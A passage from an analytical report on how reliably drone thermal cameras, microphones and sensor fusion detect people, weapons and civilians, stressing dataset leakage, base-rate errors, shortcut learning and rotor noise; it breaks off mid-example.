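How well a person stands out depends as much on the ground as on the person. Zhang and Su express this as a signal-to-clutter ratio, which is the difference in average brightness between the person and the nearby ground, divided by how much the ground's brightness varies. For example, a person whose skin and clothes average 30 degrees, on ground that averages 15 degrees and varies by 3, has a ratio of 5. If the sun warms the ground to 29 degrees, the ratio falls to 0.3 and the person almost vanishes.

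The median ratios in HIT-UAV are between 1.2 and 2.6. Pavement and parked vehicles also hold heat and form patches that look like pedestrians at low resolution. In the group of images with the lowest ratios, 78.6% of the detections were false, although many had scores low enough that a threshold would remove them.

Sheep, goats and dogs also show up as warm shapes in thermal images. A size check like the one in the Zurich search-and-rescue system filters out cows, but a goat can cover about as many pixels as a crouching child.

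Leaves break up a person's outline, and a roof hides it completely. Combining thermal images taken along a flight path can blur the leaves and make the ground behind them clearer. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) cite a drone built by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber that found 38 of 42 hidden people this way, with one false alert. It flew only about 35 metres up, at one metre per second, and the people had to keep still.

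When a person walks behind a building and comes out again, the software may start a new track and count them twice. To prevent this, Hinzmann and colleagues estimated where each person could have gone, assuming a speed of at most 1.2 metres per second in each map direction. Somebody who ran could reappear outside the expected area and be counted again.

The Zurich software also compared colours. In one example, two images of the same person had a correlation of 0.83, but so did images of two different people, because the ground affected the comparison. After the software removed the background, the correlation for the different people fell to 0.09. A heat camera alone would not provide colours to compare.

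A moving drone makes it harder to count distinct people in a crowd. Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones*, found that existing methods were unsatisfactory on such footage. Their own methods cut the counting error by 47.4%, but they don't claim this improvement specifically for thermal images.

For dense crowds, some programs assign each pixel a fraction of a person and add up the fractions instead of drawing boxes. *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026) describes DroneRGBT, a set of 3,607 paired colour and heat images from drones in which annotators marked 175,698 people, or about 49 per pair. In a comparison printed in *A Unified Multi-Task Learning Framework of Real-Time Drone Supervision for Crowd Counting* (2022), the method published with the dataset was off by an average of 7.27 people per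 image, while three methods that used only colour were off by 10.87 to 18.87.

A total can be right by accident if the software misses five people in one corner of the image and counts five who aren't there in another. The 2026 study therefore measures the error in each region of the image and adds these errors up. But even an accurate total can't support a statement such as "two armed", because the software hasn't picked out individuals it could label as armed.

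### What the accuracy figures measure

Precision is the share of the software's boxes that contain a person. Recall is the share of the people present who get a box. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so a single pair of figures describes only one setting. To cover all settings, testers lower the threshold step by step and plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is called average precision, and it is 1 for a perfect detector. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over all categories, so it equals average precision if "person" is the only category.

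Testers also have to decide when a box counts as correct. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box an annotator drew. One of Zhang and Su's detectors reached an mAP of 0.93 on HIT-UAV under that rule. Its mAP was 0.51 when averaged over a range of stricter IoU thresholds, up to 0.95. The higher figure is more relevant to a headcount, because a box that is two pixels off can fail a strict threshold and still locate the person.

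Even so, an mAP of 0.93 doesn't mean that the detector would find 93% of the people in a new village, because the test images can include streets that also appear in the training images. Frames taken seconds apart on one flight are nearly identical, and when Venkat and Anjali sorted the HIT-UAV frames into 39 blocks of recording, they found frames from every block in both the published training set and the published test set.

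Venkat and Anjali measured the difference with a small detector of their own, aiming for the same false alarm rate in both tests. It found 32.7% of the people with the published division, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. They call this comparison exploratory. They had inferred the blocks from frame numbers, without flight logs to check them, and had tuned one part of the detector on some frames that they later used as test images.

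A standard detector did much better under the stricter division. YOLO11n, a small YOLO model from 2024, found 54.5% of the people at 0.14 false alarms per frame. HIT-UAV averages 4.2 people per frame, so the model would find about 2.3 of them in an average frame, and around 94% of its detections would be real people. A detection is therefore good evidence that someone is there, but because the model missed nearly half of the people, the lack of a detection is poor evidence that an area is empty. A lower detection threshold would find more people but also produce more false alarms.

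Venkat and Anjali's scoring also treats a second detection of the same person as a duplicate, not as a false alarm. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a missing hiker, because a second box doesn't affect whether the hiker is found. But a detector could score well and still count people twice, which would make a headcount too high.

An older result suggests that detectors tend to miss the same people repeatedly. In a 2020 search-and-rescue test, a system by Hinzmann and colleagues that combined heat and colour images found about 70% of the boxes that annotators had drawn, with less than one false positive per image. Sun-heated rocks, motion blur and tiny figures made the test hard. The system also found just over 70% of the individuals at least once. If the misses had been independent, a person who appeared in five frames would have been missed in all five only about 0.2% of the time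 (0.3⁵). Some people may have appeared in only a few frames, but many were probably small or hidden every time. Watching for longer does not help if the obstacle stays the same, as with the hostages in Shawal.

The same threshold can also produce more false alarms in a new place. Venkat and Anjali tested this on colour images from mountain search exercises. They set YOLO11n's threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false alarms per frame, and at new locations it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. A reviewer who finds "threshold 0.6" in a log therefore can't tell from it how often the detector was wrong at that location.

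The drone's height also matters, because the best setup for a low pass can be useless at altitude, and vice versa. On Venkat and Anjali's own colour footage, YOLO11n processed each frame as 24 separate tiles. The walking person was among its 16 highest-scoring detections in 91.7% of the frames from 117 metres, but in only 3.8% from 9 metres.

Real operations can be harder than any of these tests. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 colour frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had reached 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on a standard benchmark, but in the search footage it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, missed members of the search team, and produced no useful lead.

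### A test with three people and two rifles

Public tests of software that looks for weapons from a drone are rare. *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes one. Clark, an Army major, wanted to give small special operations teams early warning of people approaching them. He tested SPOTR, a program by the drone maker AeroVironment that recognizes people, weapons and vehicles. SPOTR can work with infrared cameras, but the field test used an ordinary wide-angle action camera in daylight, so it doesn't show how well SPOTR works on infrared images.

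The test took place in May 2021 at a Scout camp in Virginia. Three people, two of them with imitation M4 rifles, moved around in three areas while a small quadcopter hovered at increasing heights. The table shows how many of the three people SPOTR found at each distance.

| Distance from drone to person | Gravel field | Grass, scrub and trees | Building, grass and scattered trees |
|---|---|---|---|
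| 20 m | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 m | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 30 m | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 35 m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SPOTR found both rifles from up to 15 metres over the gravel and up to 10 metres in the other two areas. The project required detection of a person at 300 metres and a weapon at 200 metres in daylight. Clark concludes that SPOTR met the required accuracy of 90% at its best distance but fell far short of the required range.

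The second conclusion is much better supported than the first. With three people, the result can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so "over 90%" means three out of three. A detector that finds each person only 37% of the time would still find all three in about one test in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Clark's repeat of the test on different ground adds some evidence, but it used the same small group and the same two rifles.

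The short range was due in large part to the lens. AeroVironment's engineers told Clark that accurate detection requires about 25 to 35 pixels per metre, or 3 to 4 centimetres per pixel. That is close to the 3.4 centimetres per pixel that Adomeit's standard for human observers implies for telling a weapon from civilian equipment. A lens with a narrower field of view would provide this detail from farther away but would cover a smaller area.

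Clark's larger headcounts come from a computer simulation of a training town. SPOTR, running on the kind of processor small drones carry, found all 13 simulated people in one area and all 6 in another from 20 metres. All of them were armed, but when the simulated drones came down to 10 metres, the software detected only two weapons in the first area and none in the second, and categorized neither of the two correctly. It did better outdoors than in the simulation, perhaps because AeroVironment had trained it on real images.

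SPOTR also categorized at most eight objects at a time, a limit the engineers had set to keep the frame rate up. The display put a white square around a detected object and a green one around a categorized object, so an attentive operator could see the difference. But a written summary that counted only the categorized people would have reported eight when there were 13, omitting five because of the limit rather than their appearance or behavior.

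### Rifles, hoes and phones

Other research on weapon detection has concentrated on the kind of images security cameras take. *Real Time Deep Learning Weapon Detection Techniques for Mitigating Lone Wolf Attacks* (2024) compares several networks and leaves thermal images of weapons to future work. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) combines body posture with the gun's appearance, which makes sense when the gun covers few pixels. But it lists more camera angles, partly hidden people, crowds, and telling aggressors from victims as further work, and a drone over a conflict would have to deal with all of these from the start.

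Staged footage differs from a conflict in ways that make a detector look better than it is. Actors hold the weapon where the camera can see it, and the developers know which model it is. Few people are in the picture, and many of them are armed. In Clark's field test, two of the three people carried rifles, so the software could raise a false alarm on only one person. The props he lists are rifles and a pickup truck. A test without hoes, pipes or crutches can't show how often the software would mistake them for rifles.

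Such mistakes are likely because the objects look similar at low resolution. If the 19 pixels of a median person in HIT-UAV cover a height of 1.75 metres, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres, or somewhat less if the camera looks down steeply. An M4 is about 84 centimetres long, so it appears as a line about nine pixels long and at most one pixel thick for most of its length. A hoe handle is longer, but it produces the same line when it points partly towards the camera. A phone and a pistol each cover about two pixels.

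Heat does little to distinguish these objects. An unfired rifle and a wooden handle are both close to air temperature after an hour outdoors, and both can appear as a thin dark line across a warm body. Metal reflects more of the sky's infrared than wood does, which sometimes helps, but the effect varies with paint, dirt and the object's angle.

Sorting objects into only "rifle" and "everything else" makes the problem worse, because the network learns only the differences that its training examples contain. If no training image shows a farmer with a hoe, the network may learn to label any long, thin object near a pair of hands as a rifle. Developers can collect such images, but they have to know what people carry in each season where the drone will fly.

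### Twenty armed people in a thousand

Even a fairly accurate weapon detector produces mostly false alarms when few people are armed. Suppose that 1,000 people pass under a drone and 20 of them are armed. The detector flags 90% of the armed people and 5% of the rest, which is 18 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are right, although the detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 people correctly.

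In general, if a is the share of people who are armed, s the share of those whom the detector catches, and f the share of unarmed people whom it wrongly flags, then:

precision = s × a / (s × a + f × (1 − a))

The table applies this to the same detector in places where different shares of people are armed.

| Armed people per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
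|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | about 3% |

A developer who tests a detector on footage in which half of the people are armed can truthfully report a precision of 95%. An operator who relies on that figure over a market town will trust the detector's alarms far too much. For nine in ten alarms to be right when 20 people in a thousand are armed, the detector could flag only two of the 980 unarmed people, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 5%.

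A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. Suppose the software raises an alarm only when it flags a person on two separate passes. If its errors on the two passes were independent, it would raise alarms for about 16 armed people and two or three unarmed ones, so 87% of its alarms would be right. But a man whose hoe was mistaken for a weapon will probably still be carrying it on the second pass. If the software makes the same mistakes both times, only 27% of its alarms will be right, the same as with one pass. A closer view, a different angle or a different sensor is therefore more useful than another minute of the same picture.

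The detector is more useful for identifying unarmed people than armed ones. Of the 933 people it doesn't flag, only two are armed. That number is low mostly because 98% of the people were unarmed to begin with, but it is still a good reason not to treat everyone in the picture as a suspect.

Even a correct alarm shows only that someone has a weapon, and that person may be a civilian, such as a shepherd who carries a rifle to guard against thieves. If half of the 20 armed people in the example were civilians, and the detector detected armed civilians and fighters at the same rate, only nine of its 67 alarms would be for fighters.

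*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a ground robot and a drone whose operator sees through a headset. The software labels a person without a gun a civilian. It draws a red box around a person with a gun and displays the network's confidence score as the probability that this person is a terrorist. These rules would classify a guard with a rifle as a probable terrorist and a fighter who isn't carrying a gun as a civilian.

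The developers suggest that a later version could distinguish an armed serviceman from an armed stranger and match faces against a database. Both ideas imply that detecting a gun is not enough to classify the person carrying it. Face matching would not work at distances where a head fills only a pixel or two.

### When background, posture or time of day produces the label

A detector can give the right answer by relying on a feature that happened to correlate with the label in its training data but does not elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

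If a team films 90% of the people with rifles at night and 90% of the people without rifles by day, a network can classify people by the coolness of the ground alone and still be right about 90% of each group. A test on images from the same filming would show the same accuracy. But the network would label nearly everyone "armed" in a village where families set out before dawn, as the passengers in Uruzgan did.

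Posture can become a shortcut in the same way. Of the human figures that Hinzmann and colleagues marked in their own thermal images, 37,081 were upright, 31 were sitting and 116 were lying down. A network trained on these images may learn to detect upright warm shapes rather than people in general. The Zurich system did find some sitting people, and its early training also used other footage. But sitting and lying people made up only 0.4% of the team's thermal examples, and in a war, people on the ground include the wounded and those taking cover.

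Zhang and Su directly tested how the background affects a detector's score. They cut figures out of images in which people stood out poorly from the ground and pasted the unchanged pixels at the same position into images in which people stood out well. This raised the score by an average of 0.15 compared with pasting the figure into an image of its own kind. Pasting in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.11. With a threshold of 0.6, an increase of 0.15 would make a figure that scored 0.5 appear on the screen as a person.

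The experiment is small, with 44 pastes in one direction and 36 in the other. It shows that the score depends on the background, but not that this dependence is always a mistake, since people are visible partly because they contrast with the ground.

A second experiment by Zhang and Su is more worrying because it shows that detectors with similar mAPs can differ in how reliable their scores are. They trained another detector on images in which they had altered the brightness of each 32-by-32-pixel square separately, which disrupted the usual relation between people and their surroundings. The two detectors were almost equally accurate, with mAPs of 0.928 for the ordinary one and 0.925 for the other. But the ordinary detector's scores were a poorer guide to whether its boxes were right. In the images with the weakest contrast, its average calibration error, which measures the gap between the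 scores and the quality of the detections, was 0.073, compared with 0.049 for the other detector.

An operator cannot spot a shortcut from the box and score on the screen either. The box surrounds the person because annotators drew the training boxes around people. The network also takes in the area around the person, so the box does not mark the pixels that produced the score. A detector that responds to the rifle and one that responds to the road can both output the same box with a score of 0.9, and both will be right as long as armed people keep to the road.

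Developers sometimes add a saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to show which pixels influenced the score. A more direct check, which Zhang and Su used, is to keep the person, change the background and see whether the score changes. A reviewer who has only a recording of the operator's screen cannot run this check.

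## Microphones on drones

A microphone could supplement a drone's infrared camera because the two sensors fail for different reasons. Sound passes through smoke and leaves and, much weakened, through walls, so a microphone might pick up people the camera can't see. It could also record a voice, a crying child, a gunshot, or the engine of a truck under a roof. The main obstacle is rotor noise, because the rotors are far closer to the microphone than anyone on the ground.

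*On-board Acoustic Measurements on Drones* (Becker and Benz, 2026) divides the pressure that reaches a drone's microphone into four parts: the wind, the air that the propellers push past it, the drone's own sound, and sound from outside, which is often the weakest. Windscreens with layers of foam, cloth and fur reduce the effects of moving air, but software has to deal with the rotor noise.

### How software picks out a voice

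The drone carries a microphone array, a group of microphones at known positions. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a scream from one side crosses an array 15 centimetres wide in a little under half a millisecond. In a method called beamforming, the software picks a direction, shifts the recordings to cancel the delays expected from that direction, and adds them up. If the scream came from there, its peaks line up and reinforce each other, while sounds from elsewhere partly cancel. The software repeats this for many directions and uses the one with the strongest result as its estimate of the direction the sound came from.

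*Egonoise Resilient Source Localization and Speech Enhancement for Drones* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a further step to remove rotor noise. A second calculation blocks sound from the chosen direction, leaving mostly rotor noise. The system uses this to estimate the noise still mixed with the voice, then subtracts it. A neural network trained on speech mixed with drone noise then cleans up the result.

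The software next turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing strength (Karpenko, *Drone sound recognition system using machine learning*). A classifier can process this picture much as it would a photograph. In *DroneAudioset*, Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) used a classifier with 527 labels and a lookup table that sorted them into human vocal sounds (such as "speech"), other human sounds (such as "clap"), non-human sounds and silence. A reviewer can read that table, but not the network that produces the scores.

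### A scream at 100 metres

Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 dB more means ten times the power. In the open, sound spreads out and loses 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold. A scream of 100 dB at 1 metre is therefore about 60 dB at 100 metres. If the rotors produce 85 dB at the microphone, their noise is 25 dB louder than the scream and has about 300 times its power. This is a signal-to-noise ratio of −25 dB.

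Suppose the drone carries 32 microphones. Adding 32 copies of the scream in step multiplies its power by 32², or 1,024. Noise that is unrelated from one microphone to the next grows only 32-fold, so the ratio improves by a factor of 32:

10 × log₁₀(32) ≈ 15 dB

The scream is then still 10 dB weaker than the noise. The real gain from simple addition is usually smaller, because every microphone picks up the same few rotors, so the noise is partly correlated across microphones. Wu and colleagues' canceller can do better because it uses that correlation to predict the noise.

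Ordinary speech is much harder to pick up. Its level falls from 65 dB at 1 metre to 25 dB at 100 metres, which is 60 dB below the rotor noise. The ideal array would reduce the gap to 45 dB.

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the greatest distance at which their method should still work:

r = 10^((S − D − T)/20)

S is the sound level of the source at 1 metre, D is the drone's noise level at the microphone, and T is the lowest signal-to-noise ratio the method can handle, before any gain from the array. With a 90 dB source, 80 dB of drone noise and a limit of −30 dB, the distance is 100 metres. This range was calculated, not measured in flight, and the tests mixed recorded speech with recorded drone noise. The table applies the formula to the example above, with 85 dB of rotor noise. Its last column subtracts an assumed 25 dB for a closed house, though the loss varies a lot with the windows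 and walls.

| Sound | Level at 1 m | Gap to rotor noise at 100 m | Calculated range outdoors | Calculated range from inside the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scream | 100 dB | 25 dB | about 180 m | about 10 m |
| Speech | 65 dB | 60 dB | about 3 m | less than 1 m |

Even on optimistic assumptions, a hovering drone's microphone can't pick up people talking inside a house. It might pick up a scream from inside if the drone came very close. Landing on the roof and stopping the rotors would remove most of the noise, but that wouldn't help a crew watching from a distance. At the height of the Predator over Uruzgan, about 4.3 kilometres, the scream would be down to 27 dB before the air absorbed any of it, and would arrive more than 12 seconds late.

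Measurements with real rotors are less encouraging than the formula. Gupta and colleagues fixed a drone to a frame indoors, ran its rotors, and played sounds from a loudspeaker 1 to 9 metres away. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The classifier scored 0.97 on voices without drone noise. With the better of two noise filters, it scored 0.87 when the voice was less than 10 dB weaker than the rotors, but 0.42 when the voice was 20 to 30 dB weaker. The scream from 100 metres is in the 20 to 30 dB range, and the speech from 100 metres is fainter than anything in the dataset.

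The classifier did far worse on knocks and claps, scoring 0.85 without the drone and never more than 0.28 with it, and it labelled many of them "silence". Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the filters, which suit speech better than other sounds. The system could therefore log somebody knocking on a wall as "silence". A reviewer could discover the error only from the original recording, which is lost if the system stores only the filtered sound.

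Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Validated UAV Audition Under Rotor Ego-Noise for Low-False-Alarm Human Detection*, used the same recordings to test whether software could detect human sound of any kind. They excluded sources whose sound would reach the drone at less than 75 dB, because many of these were nearly inaudible. A 90 dB source meets that threshold only within about 6 metres of the drone, and the 100 dB scream only within about 18.

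The model selected in advance detected 56% of the four-second clips that contained a human sound, at a setting that raised false alarms on 5% of the clips that didn't. An hour contains 900 four-second clips, so a drone over an empty valley would raise about 45 false alarms an hour. A stricter setting, with false alarms on 1% of clips, would reduce that to nine and still detect 53% of the human sounds. The stricter setting looks better, but the test used only 58 recordings, and the 56% could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 69%.

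### Where the sound came from

Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, has worked for years on finding people by their screams. Varela and Wirth (2021) presented a drone with an array of tiny microphones, the kind used in phones, and reported successful experiments in open fields. Popular Science's *This drone can detect human screams. What could go wrong?* describes a test in which a researcher screamed and then banged two pieces of wood together, and the six-rotor drone used the sounds to fly above him. In an open field, the drone could estimate a person's location within a few seconds.

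By late 2023 the system, called LUCY, had 48 microphones, and its developers planned to use 256, according to Fraunhofer's *A drone with ears* (2023). One array gives only a direction. To get a position, the drone has to hear the person from several places and find where the directions cross, which works best if the person stays put and keeps making noise. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Drone operations in disaster areas* describes this function as still being tested. None of these accounts gives a measured error, but an error of 5 degrees at 100 metres would shift the estimate sideways by about 9 metres, which may be enough to pick the wrong house.

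SonicFly, a quadcopter from Duke University, follows another quadcopter by sound alone. DroneXL (2026) reports outdoor flights in darkness, fog, direct sun and overcast weather. The follower was supposed to stay 3.5 metres behind and was off by an average of 1.34 metres, or 38% of the distance. That is accurate enough for pursuit, but the target's rotors made loud, continuous noise. A person who calls out twice and then stops is much harder to locate, and SonicFly's result is little evidence of how accurately a drone could locate someone 100 metres away.

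For human voices, the best figures come from a partly simulated test. *Active Acoustic Sensing of Ground Surface Condition Using a Drone-Mounted Speaker–Microphone Array* (2026), a study from the Institute of Science Tokyo, compared two 16-microphone arrays by combining noise recorded on a drone hovering at 5 metres with simulated calls for help and whistles. When the sounds were 10 dB weaker than the rotors, an array under the drone's body identified the right direction more than 90% of the time for almost all directions. An array on a pole, farther from the rotors but not shielded by the body, had a success rate of only about 50%, and close to zero for sounds from the direction of the rotors. When the sounds were 20 dB weaker, the shielded array's success rate also fell to about 50%.

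Researchers have not settled on the best position for the microphones. Gupta and colleagues got worse results with microphones below the drone, where the propellers blow air onto them, than above it. *Drone Audition Using a Suspended Microphone Array* (Proulx, Rojas-Perez and colleagues, 2026) proposes hanging the array from a cable to get it away from the noise. An error rate measured with one arrangement may not hold for another, even on the same drone.

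Becker and Benz hovered a drone 10 metres above a loudspeaker and could clearly separate the loudspeaker's sound from the drone's between 70 and 200 hertz, but this became harder at higher frequencies. The low range includes much engine noise and the lowest notes of a voice, but most of what makes words intelligible is higher. A drone may therefore be able to detect a running engine long before it can pick up what anyone is shouting. Chevtchenko and co-authors reviewed 49 studies on locating sounds from drones, published between 2014 and 2024. In their summary of the field, Becker and Benz say that most research is done under highly simplified conditions.

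### Gunshots

Gunshot detection is the most mature use of sound in this field, partly because gunshots are loud and easy to time. A rifle shot peaks at roughly 150 dB a metre from the muzzle. By the same arithmetic as before, it is still around 90 dB at a kilometre, as loud as the rotors in the example. The sound starts so abruptly that sensors can time its arrival precisely, and the differences between arrival times at several sensors in known positions give the shot's location.

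The microphones can be separate from the drone. *Autonomous Drone System Integrates Wireless Gunshot Detection for Rapid Response* (Macey, 2025) describes a product for American police that puts them on lamp posts. Each sensor covers up to 18 acres, a circle with a radius of about 150 metres. When the system detects a shot, it sends the coordinates to a drone, which takes off in under ten seconds and uses its own software to find people in the camera picture. These are the manufacturers' claims, and Macey gives no error rates.

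One of the two companies says that the drone can be above "the shooter" in under 20 seconds, but it can only be sure of reaching the place where the shot was fired. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, and the people still at the coordinates might be the wounded and those helping them. The sound doesn't show who fired, or whether anyone else was standing there. If the software places a box around the nearest person, it can mark the wrong person as the shooter even when the location is accurate.

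Knowing who fired would not establish whether that person is a civilian, since civilians also fire guns, for example into the air at weddings. A series of shots from two directions is better evidence of fighting than a single shot, but it can't show which people nearby are taking part.

### What a voice can say about civilian status

A baby's cry is probably the most useful sound for protecting civilians. It is strong evidence that at least one civilian is present, and it might get through a wall that blocks all the infrared. It doesn't show whether the adults inside are the child's family or fighters who have taken over the house.

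Language is weaker evidence. The passengers in Uruzgan were Hazaras, most of whom speak a form of Persian, while the Taliban recruited mainly among Pashto speakers. If anyone had heard them, their language would have counted against the label "Taliban". But treating Pashto as a sign of Taliban membership would put every Pashto-speaking farmer under suspicion. Language can suggest which community a person comes from, but it can't distinguish a civilian from a fighter from the same village.

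For his thesis, Karpenko worked with Ukrainian military representatives to build software that recognises the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed attack drone, from microphones on the ground. The sound could stand for "enemy" only because Russia alone was using that drone, a fact that the microphones don't record. A classifier can still recognise an engine correctly when its sound no longer reliably indicates which side is using it. Ukraine later had a long-range attack drone of its own, but Karpenko didn't compare the two sounds, and thought he would very probably have been refused access to the Ukrainian models. The Shahed's engine also sounds much like a motorcycle.

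The training recordings are another limitation. Both Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues took their speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading English audiobooks. The software may miss somebody whispering in Arabic or shouting in Pashto because they sound too different from these recordings, but neither team compared languages, so the size of the problem is unknown.

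Better evidence shows that a change of setting matters. One of the networks that Wei and colleagues trained ranked a clip with a human sound above one without it 74% of the time when the clips were artificially mixed. On recordings with real rotors, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another network scored only 65% on the artificial clips but 72% on the real ones, so a buyer who compared the two on artificial clips would have chosen the one that did worse with real rotors.

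Silence is very weak evidence that a house is empty. People sleep, and people who hear an armed drone overhead have good reason to keep quiet, whether or not they are fighters. The formula used for the heat check in Shawal applies here too. If the chance that a house is occupied is 50%, and the drone would hear the occupants only 5% of the time, hearing nothing reduces the chance to about 49%. Software that treated a quiet house as empty on that evidence would be making a serious mistake.

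### Intercepted calls are a different kind of sound

A phone's microphone is a few centimetres from the speaker's mouth, so an intercepted call avoids rotor noise. It can contain names, plans and a recognisable voice, which makes it much better evidence of a person's role than a scream recorded from the air. Reports about "AI audio" in war can refer to intercepted calls or to sound recorded by drones, and success with calls doesn't show that a drone's microphone can pick up what is happening in a building.

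The New York Times reported the best-known case in April 2025. Israeli intelligence was looking for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza who it believed was hiding in tunnels. Engineers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, added AI to an audio tool developed about ten years earlier. Officers listened to Biari's calls, and the tool estimated where he was calling from. The newspaper described the result only as an approximate location. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023 and killed him. According to Airwars, more than 125 civilians also died.

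The size of the area matters as much as the identity of the caller. Suppose a tool locates a man to within 100 metres in a district with 50,000 inhabitants per square kilometre. A circle of that radius contains about 1,600 people. Even if the tool matched the man's voice and placed him in the circle correctly, its output would include nothing about the other people there. The public account doesn't show how much of the civilian toll resulted from uncertainty about the caller's position and how much from the choice of bombs and the decision to strike.

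## ISOLATE and the combining of evidence into a threat estimate

A drone with an infrared camera and a microphone makes two incomplete records of the same people. Software has to combine them to produce a single label, a step called sensor fusion, and the way it does so can change the label. The American company Soar Technology and several partners built ISOLATE, a research system, for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ISOLATE's robots approached people in a town, recorded their reactions, and combined this evidence to estimate who might be a threat. In both cases, the result depends heavily on whether two clues are separate or are the same clue in two forms.

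### Where the recordings meet

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine data from the sensors. Early fusion combines the raw data, for example by merging the pictures from a heat camera and a colour camera into one. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists several ways to do this. The simplest takes a weighted average of the two brightness values at each pixel. Some methods split each picture into broad shapes and fine detail and combine these separately. Others use the heat image to adjust the brightness of the colour image without changing its colours.

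The two images have to line up closely, because at 25 centimetres per pixel, an error of two pixels moves a man's heat half a metre sideways, entirely off his body. Sound has no pixels, so software can't average it with a heat image and can at most feed both recordings into the same network.

Early fusion can destroy evidence that a reviewer would need. If the software takes a plain average of the two pictures and stores only the result, a pixel value of 120 could have come from 200 in one and 40 in the other, or from 120 in both. The reviewer can't tell which sensor showed the bright spot.

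In mid fusion, each sensor has its own network layers, which reduce its recording to a list of numbers called learned features. The software joins the lists, and further layers turn them into one score. The numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, so a reviewer can learn very little from reading them. A reviewer who has the original recordings and the right version of the model can still rerun the model with one sensor blanked out and see whether the score changes.

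In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete classifier, and a rule combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the highest. This gives a reviewer the most to inspect. If a log records 0.5 for infrared, 0.8 for audio and a rule that averages the two, the reviewer can see that the audio score raised the average above a threshold of 0.6. The reasons for each score are still as hard to recover as before.

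Late fusion discards details that matter only in combination. The bang of a rifle fired 343 metres away arrives one second after the flash. A program can check that delay if it has both recordings, but not if it has only a score for "flash" and a score for "bang". It may then join a flash from one place with a bang from another.

Some recent systems change the weight of each sensor with the conditions, which improves detection, according to the survey. It makes sense to rely less on a heat camera when the ground is as warm as a body. But a reviewer then needs to know the weights the system used when it assigned the label, as well as the general rule.

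### People, horses and nine sensors

*Collaborative Multi-sensor Classification via Sparsity-based Representation* (2014) combines infrared with sound to classify people, using recordings by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The sensors stood beside a path rather than on a drone. They included four microphones, three seismic sensors, an ultrasonic sensor, and a passive infrared sensor, which reacts to moving heat but doesn't form a picture.

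People walked or ran along the path and back 68 times. On half of the trips they led animals, including horses, dogs, a mule and a donkey. Some carried a backpack or a metal pipe. The software had to distinguish people alone from people with animals. The researchers would have preferred to test it on distinguishing people from wild animals, as a border patrol might need, but footsteps of wild animals alone were too hard to collect.

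The method compares a new recording with a library of short segments from labelled trips. For each sensor, it looks for an approximation of the form

Y = D × A + L

Y is the new recording, D is the library, A is a set of weights, most of them zero, and L is interference. The calculation favors weights that use the same few library segments for every sensor. The software then rebuilds the recording twice, once from the "people only" segments and once from the "people with animals" segments, and chooses the category with the smaller total error across all sensors.

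This method combines features, but it is much easier to inspect than a deep network. The weights in A show which earlier recordings the new one resembled, so a reviewer could find, for example, that a label was based mainly on recordings of two trips with a horse.

The researchers trained the software on recordings from one day and tested it on 60 samples from another. One version of the method was right 78.7% of the time on average with a single sensor (about 13 mistakes), and 91.7% with several (5 mistakes). With the two days swapped, the figures were 77.5% and 92.4%.

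How the software combined the sensors mattered as much as how many there were. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, improved only from 60.6% with one sensor to 70.6% with several, which was still worse than the best method did with one. Much of the difference came from the term L, which lets the method estimate and remove the wind or engine noise that sensors close together all pick up. Adding L to a simpler version of the method raised its result with several sensors from 77.2% to 90.3%. On a drone, the shared noise would come mainly from the rotors.

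Two of the microphones broke down during part of the test recordings. This lowered the average for single sensors, so some of the gain from combining sensors probably comes from protection against a faulty microphone, which is a benefit of having several. The experiment is weaker evidence about adding infrared to sound, because only two of the six combinations included the infrared sensor and the averages don't separate its contribution.

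Some systems that detect drones also combine sound and heat. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) describes a thermal camera, a video camera and a microphone mounted on a tripod. The audio classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93, and combining the sensors made the system less prone to false detections. But as with SonicFly, the targets were noisy drones rather than people.

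### One pipe, two cues

A program that combines separate cues must assume something about how they are related. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in an area are armed, so the odds that any one of them is armed are 1 to 9. A heat camera shows a long, thin line across the body of 60% of the armed people and 10% of the unarmed ones. The cue's likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 6. A microphone, on a drone close enough to hear it over the rotors, picks up a metallic clank from 40% of the armed people and 10% of the unarmed ones, so the clank's likelihood ratio is 4.

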